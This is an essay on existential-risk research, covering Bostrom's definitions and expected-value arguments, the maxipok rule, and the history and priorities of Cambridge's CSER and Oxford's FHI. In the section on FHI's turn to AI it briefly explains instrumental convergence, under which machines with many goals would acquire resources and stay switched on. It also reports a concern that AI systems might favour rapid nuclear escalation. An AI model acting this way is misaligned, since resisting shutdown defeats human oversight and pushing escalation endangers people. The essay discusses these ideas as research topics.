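# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the tension between risk research and beneficial AI

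## Existential risk and the organisations founded to study it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A small academic field developed around the idea in the first two decades of this century, with well-known centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley. Its researchers study dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI).

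Scientists worried about human extinction long before existential risk became a field of study. Veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. In the 1980s Carl Sagan and his colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". Most of this work dealt with one danger at a time. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) date its beginning as a unified subject to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that treated all such dangers as a single category.

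### What counts as existential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person (personal), a local population (local) or all of humankind (global). Intensity is how badly the group is harmed. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or cope with it, while a "terminal" harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a national recession is local and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

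The clause about potential carries the definition well beyond extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept it and extended the scale of scope past the living, up to "pan-generational" harms, which affect all or almost all future generations. He also divided existential catastrophes into four classes:

- Human extinction, if it comes before technological maturity, by which Bostrom means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.
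- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that level.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity gets there in a way that is bad beyond repair. One of his examples is a wealthy civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there in good order and later loses its prospects for good.

He considers the other failures about as serious as extinction. By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, so people who changed themselves into another kind of being would not have suffered a catastrophe by doing so. Permanently preventing such a change might be a catastrophe.

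Whether something counts as a risk here depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the disaster out at the time.

Global catastrophic risk is a broader term than existential risk and covers very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) collects work on dangers ranging from natural disasters to totalitarianism. Baum's (2009) review of the book gives its rough threshold as ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. Moderate global warming could pass that threshold and still be endurable in Bostrom's sense. Runaway warming that left the planet uninhabitable would also be an existential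 catastrophe.

Some definitions are narrower. A United States statute of December 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limits "existential risk" to outcomes that result in human extinction. The Cambridge centre's website once described an existential risk as a threat to the existence of the whole species, according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The choice of definition matters most for catastrophes that leave people alive.

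### Three cases on the boundary

Bostrom's 2002 paper classes genocide as a local and terminal risk, since a people perishes, as several Native American nations did, but humankind continues. He puts a decade-long Nazi-style Reich and a world war fought with conventional weapons among the global but endurable risks. He calls both extremely horrible and says they could be terminal for the groups they persecuted. A genocide with fewer than ten million victims might not meet the 2008 threshold for a global catastrophe unless the material damage was enormous.

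A nuclear war that killed half of humanity, some four billion people, would pass that threshold about four hundred times over. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuilt civilisation. Rebuilding could take several million years, a delay Bostrom considers brief. In 2002 he thought recovery uncertain, partly because modern societies may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society could most easily reach. By 2013 he was more inclined to expect recovery, even after a complete collapse, and he asked anyone who predicted otherwise to explain what would prevent it.

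The war might not turn out to be an existential catastrophe, but the possibility of it is still an existential risk because no one can be certain that humanity would recover. Bostrom did not regard a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk.

His emphasis on recovery comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

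A stable world dictatorship could qualify as an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Bostrom describes a world government that permanently halts technological progress, and a regime in which a small group controls the first superintelligent machine and shapes the future around its own values. He suggests that mass surveillance and chemical control of the brain might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. The dictatorship would have to be permanent to qualify, and one that fell after ten years would be endurable. According to Beard and Torres, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in 2015 to define existential risk by the loss of expected value instead, partly to include regimes that oppress people for a time and then collapse. Even a permanent dictatorship does not qualify under the American statute, because its subjects survive.

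### Why the dictatorship ranks above the genocide

In 2013, Bostrom went beyond classifying risks and argued that an existential risk is more serious than any other kind of risk with the same probability. His argument rests on the stated assumptions that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life of a given length and quality counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. He describes this view as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and does not try to settle whether it is correct.

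The arithmetic is short. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the future holds 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8, then has an expected value of

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million. A genocide with ten million victims takes 10^7 lives. On these assumptions, a minute reduction in existential risk counts for ten times as much as certainly preventing the genocide. Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for space colonisation and for minds that run on computers, widen the gap enormously. A permanent dictatorship would leave some of the future's value intact, but if it forfeited most of that value the comparison would come out much the same.

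Bostrom hedges the conclusion. He offers "maxipok", his advice to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb, grants that morality has other ends, and acknowledges unsolved problems in reasoning about extremely small chances of vast gains. The ranking also holds only if the two outcomes are equally likely. Genocides have happened repeatedly, but no world dictatorship has ever existed, let alone a permanent one, so any estimate of its likelihood is a judgement with no track record to draw on.

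In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically gave 10–20% for this century, and he warned that such figures depend heavily on subjective judgement. The cosmologist Martin Rees gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century, a comparable estimate that Beard and Torres regard as having little scientific value.

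Some of the hostility to this reasoning comes from how it sounds. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that the worst disasters people had lived through, including the two world wars, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he observed that the Holocaust scarcely registers on a graph of world population. Both remarks concern the very long run, and the 2002 passage does acknowledge the tragedy for those affected. But someone who thinks the wrong of genocide lies in what the killers do to their victims, not in its effect on population, has little reason to accept the scale on which Bostrom compares a small extinction risk with mass murder. They can reject his assumptions precisely because they imply that such a risk outweighs ten million murders. Beard and Torres mention a reply of this form, and it seems fair. It still allows a case for preventing extinction on other grounds,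 such as the deaths of everyone alive, but no longer multiplies the stakes by an astronomical number of possible future lives.

### Ideas behind the dispute

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It took shape after 2009, and Toby Ord co-founded one of its early organisations, Giving What We Can. Its members at first concentrated on global poverty and diseases such as malaria. They later took up animal suffering and the far future, comparing causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability.

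Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that people alive today can affect whether they ever live. Beard and Torres estimate that by about 2020 a large portion of existential risk scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists who held this view.

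On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so merely possible people do not count. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the underlying idea as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Extinction would still be terrible for everyone it killed, but the 10^16 possible future lives would not count. Such a view can also change what qualifies as an existential risk. Bostrom noticed in 2002 that if "desirable" refers to what is good for people now alive, even a smooth transition to a far better world in eighty years' time would be an existential risk, since nearly all of them would die before it came. He left that problem open.

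Opportunity cost is the good that the same money, time or attention would have done in its next best use. Bostrom uses this idea when he complains about altruism wasted on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Critics of existential-risk research apply the same reasoning to the research itself.

### The organisations

Four organisations recur in the dispute.

- **2000:** The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Beard and Torres date the founding to 2005.
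- **2005:** Bostrom established the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) within Oxford's philosophy faculty. It closed on 16 April 2024.
- **2012:** The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at Cambridge. Despite the name, a paper that supplied the framework for much of its research, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), classifies global catastrophic risks.
- **2014:** The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, followed.

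According to Beard and Torres, money and people from effective altruism supported FHI and MIRI and helped to found the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. The movement's judgements about where money and careers do the most good are therefore relevant to all four organisations.

Bostrom anticipated some of the opposition in his *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), where the questions include whether society should stop technological progress and whether it would be better to help people who exist now and need it. Critics today make three main charges. The first is that warnings about catastrophe slow down technologies that would save or improve lives. The second is that donors fund speculative research with money that could relieve suffering now. The third is that talk of extinction distracts the public and lawmakers from harms that AI already causes.

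## How CSER describes its purpose and what it works on

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge. Rees was a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society. Tallinn was a software engineer who had helped create Skype.

### The founders' reasons

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the *New York Times*, Price (2013) describes how the three came together. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price had heard the suggestion that AI might be dangerous, but he had never met anyone from the software business who took it so seriously. In Cambridge he introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had been writing about technological catastrophe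 since 2003 and worried most about biotechnology.

The University of Cambridge's November 2012 launch article begins with the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good predicted an "ultra-intelligent" machine that would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be humanity's last invention. He thought human survival depended on building it. Price and Tallinn feared that the machine might instead threaten human survival. They reasoned that brains prove matter can think in a space the size of a skull, so it seemed irresponsible to assume that computers never would. Computers that could write programs as well as people do might then develop their own technology and permanently outpace humans.

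Price used gorillas to explain how this could hurt people without malice from the machines. Gorillas are dying out, he said, because humans control their environment and arrange it to suit themselves, not because humans are actively hostile to them. The comparison answers the objection that a machine would have no motive to attack anyone. It is weaker as a prediction. Gorillas did not design humans, but engineers decide what to build and what it is for, so the comparison applies only if they lose control of the result.

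Price argued in his essay that human intelligence is an accident of biology, limited by the size of the birth canal and a small supply of energy. Intelligence is also why humans dominate the planet. He thought technology would probably get around the biological limits, and people would then lose the fixed advantage they have always relied on. He answered those who say computers will never really think by arguing that what matters is how well a machine can control its surroundings. An automated furniture factory that took over resources people need to live would be dangerous even if it could not do philosophy. He also challenged doubters to say how far a machine could get along the path from fish to early mammals to humans, and what biology did after that point that no machine could do.

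These arguments make the danger hard to rule out, but they don't show that it is likely, and Price did not claim they did. He had seen no strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism, and no compelling grounds for confidence either. He borrowed Tallinn's analogy of a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely. The analogy suits a research centre, since research costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. It gives much less support to holding back a technology that would save lives, because that precaution would itself lead to deaths.

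The founders also wanted to make the subject respectable. Price told the university that if these risks were real, leaving them outside "serious" investigation because they sounded like science fiction would be an additional danger. He defined them more narrowly than Bostrom had, as catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technology. He left out asteroids and volcanoes, which he considered better studied and probably smaller threats.

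Some people have always worried more about other risks than about AI. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that designer bacteria concerned him most and that AI risk seemed far-fetched by comparison. Rees told Physics Today (2026) that his worst nightmares are an engineered pandemic and the breakdown of global electricity and internet networks.

### The four aims

CSER's *About us* page sets out four aims:

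- Reduce risk: lower the risk of human extinction or civilisational collapse.
- Study risks: understand extreme risks from emerging technologies and human activity, and develop methods for identifying and evaluating future ones.
- Collaboration: develop strategies for prevention and mitigation with academics, industry and policymakers, so as to gain the benefits of technological progress and avoid its risks.
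- Community: foster a reflective, interdisciplinary and global community whose members study individual aspects of existential risk and combine what they learn.

The first aim is broader than the centre's name suggests, because it includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity might recover. CSER now names global catastrophic risks alongside existential ones on its home page. The centre has also moved beyond Price's restriction to technology and has published on planetary defence, the protection of the Earth from asteroids and comets.

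This breadth lets CSER justify much of its work without counting possible future lives, because preventing a collapse protects people who are alive now. A paper that CSER describes in its report for September 2019 to February 2020 goes further and argues against extinction without counting future people. On a person-affecting view, if everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out, the decision would seem to wrong nobody. The paper argues that it would wrong earlier generations, who sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for posterity and whose sacrifices would become less worthwhile. This argument assumes that people can wrong the dead, which is contested.

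### Benefits against catastrophe

CSER writes that it wants to "reap the enormous benefits of technological progress" while safely avoiding catastrophic pitfalls. This aim rules out both giving up advanced technology altogether and pursuing it without regard to the worst case, which leaves guiding how it develops. In the 2020 report, CSER describes the policy challenge as unlocking the social benefits of new technologies while reducing their risks, and hopes that working with industry will nudge powerful companies towards more responsible practices.

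The sentence contains no rule for cases in which safety costs some of the benefit. Take an invented example. A new technology would save a million lives a year. Delaying it for two years of safety work would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive by one in ten thousand. The delay costs two million lives and saves, in expectation,

8 × 10^9 × 10^-4 = 800,000 lives,

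so it looks like a mistake if only people now alive count. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives included, the same delay saves a trillion. CSER's wording is compatible with both answers. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, would favour the delay, but it does not appear among CSER's aims. The aims also leave open how much evidence of danger would justify a delay and who should order one.

Some of the centre's researchers favour restraint on fossil fuels. The publications CSER lists under global justice include several reports, co-written by its former researcher Natalie Jones, on closing the "production gap", the amount by which planned fossil-fuel production exceeds what climate targets allow. The position on AI research is less settled. A paper in the 2020 report examines the conflict between openness and prudence, two principles of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. It traces disagreements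 about publishing potentially harmful research to people's differing beliefs and values, and explores what responsible norms might look like. The positions probably differ because scientists can measure the damage from burning coal far better than the damage from publishing a particular AI result.

Safety measures can sometimes do harm even when they preserve a technology's benefits. Rees told Physics Today that a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen, and that he worries about how to eliminate the risk without intrusive surveillance. Such surveillance might preserve the benefits of biotechnology but badly damage privacy.

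### The research themes

In 2020 CSER grouped its research under biological risks, the global environment, AI and the management of extreme technological risks in general. It also has a theme on global justice, and some of its researchers study systemic risk.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which CSER produced with the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and other partners, is among the centre's best-known publications on AI. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2018) records worldwide media coverage of the paper and extensive interest from policymakers. The paper's 26 authors asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over the following five years, and how to prevent it. Starting from an expert workshop, they examined scenarios in digital, physical and political security, including automated phishing, drone attacks and fabricated video. They expected AI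 to make familiar attacks cheaper, enable new ones, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. They urged researchers to consider misuse in their work and policymakers to collaborate closely with researchers. The scenarios involve people misusing fairly ordinary software rather than machines like those in Price's gorilla comparison. The paper gives no probabilities for them, so it is difficult to score as a forecast.

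In biology, CSER has used horizon scanning, a structured way of asking experts which little-known developments deserve attention. For a study published in 2017, about thirty European and American experts identified 70 issues in biological engineering and narrowed them to 20 over several rounds. The final list includes hopes, such as vaccines grown in plants and crops with better photosynthesis, and dangers, such as illegal drugs made by engineered organisms. CSER researchers presented the list at a 2017 meeting of the states party to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the centre held a second scan in October 2019. Such scans collect informed opinion but do not measure how dangerous each item is, and another thirty experts might have chosen differently.

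*Climate Endgame* (2022), a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) led by Luke Kemp, then a CSER researcher, came out of the environmental theme. Kemp and ten colleagues asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They reviewed research on extreme warming and on the part climate played in past mass extinctions and collapses, but gave no probability for worldwide collapse or human extinction. They concluded that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst cases, and proposed a research agenda on mass deaths, on chains of failure through war, political instability and financial crisis, and on how such dangers combine. In one illustration, with high emissions and high population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, up from about 30 million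 today.

Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in the same journal that climate research already relies too heavily on implausibly high emissions. That is a reasonable criticism of the two billion figure, which depends on such a scenario. It is a weaker objection to studying extreme warming, because temperatures could rise further than expected even at moderate emissions if the climate is more sensitive than scientists' best estimates.

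CSER's work on global justice starts from the claim that many global risks come from choices made in a deeply unequal world. The centre argues that injustice helps cause hazards such as climate change and makes people more vulnerable to them. For example, industry-funded disinformation delays action, and the communities most exposed to disease or a changing climate have little power over how others manage the risk. CSER cites over a century of disaster studies to argue that inequality slows recovery. It expects the same after a global catastrophe, though this extrapolates from smaller disasters.

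Under this theme, CSER also counts the European colonisation of the Americas, in which potentially over 80% of the indigenous population was lost, among the past global catastrophes that researchers should learn from. It adds that its own privilege, and Cambridge's, rests on that legacy. Bostrom, by contrast, classed the destruction of several Native American nations as a local disaster.

In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, a paper under this theme about justice between generations, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan asked how political institutions could take account of people who do not yet exist. They compared attempts in Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales, looked for reasons why some succeeded and others failed, and made recommendations for England. CSER also founded an all-party parliamentary group for future generations,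 which advised on drafting a Future Generations Bill that campaigners launched in Parliament in February 2020.

Systemic risk arises when parts of a society depend on one another, so that trouble in one part spreads to the rest. CSER's Constantin Arnscheidt studies how these connections contribute to global catastrophic risk. The University of Cambridge announced a panel with him on this subject, and the panel's organisers reported preliminary evidence of significant gaps between awareness of global threats and institutions' capacity to manage them.

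In an earlier project, CSER researchers modelled the Western Roman Empire from 500 BCE to 500 CE with differential equations linking the size of the army, the territory it had conquered, and the production and debasement of coins. They concluded that the empire could have prevented its decline by ending the debasement of its coinage and reducing both army and territory under Marcus Aurelius, which they thought would have required a high degree of central control. A model with so few variables can show how these pressures might have reinforced each other, but it cannot establish that they brought Rome down, and it is even weaker evidence about a modern economy.

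CSER has also worked on the field's methods. Its researchers built The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography that combines human screening with machine learning and updates every month. In the first ten months, 51 participants screened 10,001 abstracts. Another study reviewed methods for estimating the probability of existential hazards. It found no single best method, but it found that the existential-risk community often repeats claims from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. This criticism from inside the field is a further reason for caution about the estimates that Bostrom reported.

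The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* page credits CSER with getting governments and AI businesses worldwide to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures against it. The parliamentary group is a concrete example of this influence. The broader claim is the university's own assessment, and CSER's effect is hard to separate from that of other organisations making similar arguments at the same time.

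### How much of the work concerns AI

Publications give the most direct basis for an estimate. Three of the centre's periodic reports state the subject of each publication from the period they cover. The report for winter 2019–20 lists six peer-reviewed papers and six policy reports, the one for late 2021 lists ten papers, and the one for the first quarter of 2022 lists five papers and four reports (CSER 2022). The table counts a publication as work on AI if its stated subject is AI or a use of AI.

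| Period | Publications | On AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 – February 2020 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| September – December 2021 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| January – March 2022 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Total | 31 | 8 | 26% |

Including a borderline case, a report on privacy and personalised targeting, would raise the total to 29%. A fair estimate for 2019–22 is therefore about a quarter, and a plausible range is a fifth to a third. The count weights a short policy report the same as a paper that took years, and it doesn't measure money or working hours.

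Two of the 14 internal seminars in CSER's 2020 report had AI as their stated subject, but AI accounted for a larger share of the centre's outside contacts. Three of the six bodies whose decision-makers CSER singled out as highlights were Google, DeepMind and the Partnership on AI. Someone who knew the centre mainly through its dealings with industry could easily overestimate how much of its research concerned AI.

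There is less evidence for the period after 2022. Judging by their titles, none of the nine news items CSER posted between 6 June and 8 November 2024 concerned AI. Their subjects included pandemics, trade and nuclear catastrophe. The staff list CSER published in January 2025 includes nine research associates and senior research associates but does not give their fields. At least one of them works on AI, since Shahar Avin has a long record of work in that field.

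The same list describes several people who worked on AI at CSER in 2020 as former staff. They include Jess Whittlestone and John Burden, whom CSER had hired to study forms of artificial general intelligence and their risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former executive director, now runs a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility. Cambridge also has the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER launched in 2016 to work on AI. This suggests that AI's share of CSER's own research did not grow after 2022 and may have shrunk, even as public interest in AI rose.

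Complaints about AI-risk research therefore apply directly to only a minority of CSER's work. Within that minority, the publications on AI in agriculture and on AI and competition law cover subjects that matter even if no catastrophe results.

### The centre in 2026

CSER belongs to the University of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023 and also houses the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute offers a master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which takes nine months full-time or 21 months part-time. Students have at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision for their essays and dissertation, according to the university. Applications for the October 2027 intake opened on 9 September 2026. There is also a PhD of the same name, whose students can draw on CSER's network of researchers.

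The course covers existential risk within the wider study of global risk. The University of Cambridge says it teaches both the need for high-quality research and "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices". Students also learn to evaluate perspectives on existential risk on ethical and epistemological grounds. The founders wanted academic respectability for a subject that many people associated with science fiction, and two degree programmes are some evidence that they achieved it, at least in Cambridge.

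S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, directs the centre. She almost certainly became director in March 2025, the date given in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* profile. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, a news item of 5 May 2026, calls her the new director but also says that she joined "last year". The staff list of January 2025 has her as a research affiliate and the historian Matthew Connelly as director, a post he had taken up in July 2023 (CSER, 2023).

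Her research covers nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. CSER's 2026 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk covered a similar range of topics. Its main focus was governance, with sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and health security, according to the call for posters on *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, a page published by C2D3, the university's data-science centre.

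In May 2026, Amadae launched a nuclear weapons course for ordinary citizens. She and colleagues at Cambridge and Helsinki wrote a free textbook, *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*, which is also the basis of an open university course on Helsinki's website. It covers subjects from alliances to cyber-attacks on warhead facilities and makes a case for democratic participation in nuclear policy. Amadae argues that a generation of arms-control experts has died and that others must now pass on what they knew.

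In her account, AI could worsen the older danger of nuclear weapons. She told the university that leaders might have only about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch them and could rely on AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation.

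## How FHI and MIRI set their priorities

CSER organises its work by type of danger. FHI, in Oxford, started from the broader question of where humanity is heading and what people alive now can do about it. MIRI, in Berkeley, has always worked on artificial intelligence, but its aims for the technology have changed more than once.

### FHI's big-picture questions

On its first website, in October 2005, FHI announced that it would try to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". The staff rewrote this mission statement many times, and Sandberg (2024) reproduces the versions in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The most practical version, from 2016, limited the institute to questions that were critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected, and that its researchers had some idea how to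 answer. Effective altruists compare causes in much the same way, and Sandberg describes an exchange of ideas between the movement and the institute.

FHI applied such conditions to human enhancement, for example. The ethics of improving people's minds and bodies dominated the institute's first years, when it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, its director. By about 2010 the subject still attracted plenty of academic and public interest, but the staff thought it mattered less than AI and global catastrophes, and most of them moved on. Sandberg calls this typical of FHI, which looked for topics others overlooked, showed that research on them could make progress, and then left them to the people it had attracted.

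The institute called its central subject macrostrategy, the study of how humanity's long-term future may depend on what people do now. Much of the work involved looking for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would radically change the value of a whole course of action. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding the map upside down. If such discoveries are possible, a few philosophers looking for them could do more good than a large team that efficiently pursues the wrong goal. But almost any question might turn out to be crucial, so the idea is little help in choosing what to study.

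FHI's list was long. One study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to put an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. A species that faced a high yearly risk from volcanoes and asteroids would be unlikely to last as long as humans have. This inference needs care because survivors will always find that their own species has avoided extinction, however dangerous their planet is. After allowing for this, the three researchers made a strong case that the dangers people create are greater than the natural ones, which supports the attention all three organisations give to technology.

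Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined a problem with estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, but one in every thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake is then a million times larger than the chance they calculated, so their result is weak evidence that the experiment is safe. The three applied this reasoning to particle accelerators and found the earlier safety analysis somewhat flawed.

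Even the work on extraterrestrial life was related to risk. If life is common in the universe but no other civilisation is visible, something may regularly destroy civilisations before they spread, and humanity may not have met it yet. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord later argued that scientists know too little about the origin of life to be surprised that no other civilisations are visible, which makes this worry less pressing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI researchers also helped to estimate how well different government restrictions worked. The resulting paper became one of the most cited in the history of the journal *Science*.

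### How maxipok ranks two projects

Maxipok is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom intended the rule for people who want to do good impartially.

Two hypothetical projects cost the same. One would monitor laboratories for engineered pandemics, and the other would develop a malaria vaccine. In this example, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century without either project is 10%, so the chance of an OK outcome is 90%. The monitoring project is unlikely to work, but would reduce the danger slightly if it did. The vaccine will probably work and would save five million lives, but it would barely affect existential risk, perhaps by making a few countries more stable.

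| | Pandemic monitoring | Malaria vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project works | 20% | 90% |
| Fall in existential risk if it works | 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |
| Expected fall in existential risk | 0.02 points | 0.0009 points |
| Chance of an OK outcome | 90.02% | 90.0009% |
| Expected lives saved from malaria | 0 | 4.5 million |

The third row is the product of the first two, and the fourth is the third plus 90%. Under maxipok, projects are ranked only by the fourth row, so the malaria deaths don't affect the ranking. The monitoring project comes first because it adds about 22 times as much to the chance of an OK outcome.

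Someone who counts only people now alive would choose differently. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, the monitoring project saves an expected

8 × 10^9 × 0.0002 = 1.6 million lives,

while the vaccine saves about 4.6 million, including a small contribution from its effect on existential risk. The vaccine wins by nearly three to one. Maxipok reverses the order because it treats the loss of humanity's future as so much worse than anything else that other benefits can serve only to break ties. Bostrom had argued in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" that on one form of utilitarianism reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recalls.

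The ranking also depends on the assumption that the monitoring project has a 20% chance of working. If the true chance were below 0.9%, the vaccine would rank first under maxipok. Nobody has a track record of preventing existential catastrophes that would show which figure is closer, and FHI's own work on small probabilities gives reason to distrust anyone who claims to know. Malaria researchers can run trials, but maxipok doesn't correct for this difference in the quality of the evidence. A speculative project can therefore rank above an ordinary one whose chances have been carefully estimated, just because someone guessed a high probability for it.

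Longtermists raise a different objection. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that the rule assumes a "dichotomy", in which possible futures cluster at two extremes with little in between. If that were so, avoiding catastrophe would be nearly all that mattered. Forethought's newsletter version, also titled *Against Maxipok*, gives a counterexample. The world's governments could merge into one strong government, which would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the status quo has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the world government has a value of 95. Maxipok still favours the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

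One reader of *Against Maxipok* commented that it makes no sense to call a heuristic false, because a rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer and should be judged by how often it does better than the alternatives. That is a fair defence of what Bostrom wrote, but it is less reassuring if the wrong answers are concentrated in decisions about who controls powerful technology, which are among the decisions existential-risk researchers most want to influence.

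Maxipok explains FHI's choice of subject better than its choice of projects. None of the mission statements that Sandberg collected mentions the rule. FHI had only a few staff and no reliable way to estimate how a philosophy paper changes the probability of extinction, so it could not have applied the calculation above to its own work. Bostrom told supporters in 2006 that the research agenda was "opportunistic", meaning that it favoured questions that could be analysed and where new insight would help humanity most.

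### The turn to AI

In 2002, Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He offered this rough order as a basis for discussion. His example of the danger was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

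In 2009 Nick Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, circulated an early manuscript there, and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. Sandberg dates the start of FHI's shift towards AI to the 2011 conference, so the book was both a result and a cause of the shift. Its success brought in much more money, which let FHI shift further towards AI.

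Much of the argument rests on two claims that FHI researchers formalised in these years. The orthogonality thesis is that a high level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with many different goals would have reason to do the same things along the way, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Together, the two claims explain how the machine in Bostrom's example could kill without malice, but they don't show that engineers will build such a machine. That depends on how well people can choose and check a system's goals, a problem now called alignment.

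The institute soon decided that solving alignment would not be enough, because developers might not use the solution. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to set up a programme on the governance of AI. It grew into FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to escape administrative restrictions. Other staff surveyed AI experts about when machines would match people and found little consensus. Sandberg thinks there is good reason to doubt the forecasts, both individually and on average.

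The list of key papers that the Future of Humanity Institute left on its website gives a rough measure of how far the turn went. The figures below show how the share of papers filed under AI safety or AI governance changed over time. They exclude the three papers that predate the institute and count a paper that appears twice only once.

| Period | Key papers | On AI safety or governance | Share |
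|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 2011–2014 | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| 2015–2023 | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| Total | 58 | 17 | 29% |

The staff chose these papers at the end, when AI had become famous, and may have favoured work that by then looked prescient. Adding the papers on digital minds, which are about whether software could be conscious, would raise the last period's share to 46%. Either way, AI became the largest single subject, but most of the later papers concern other things, including engineered pathogens, moral uncertainty and the limits of space travel.

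### The closure

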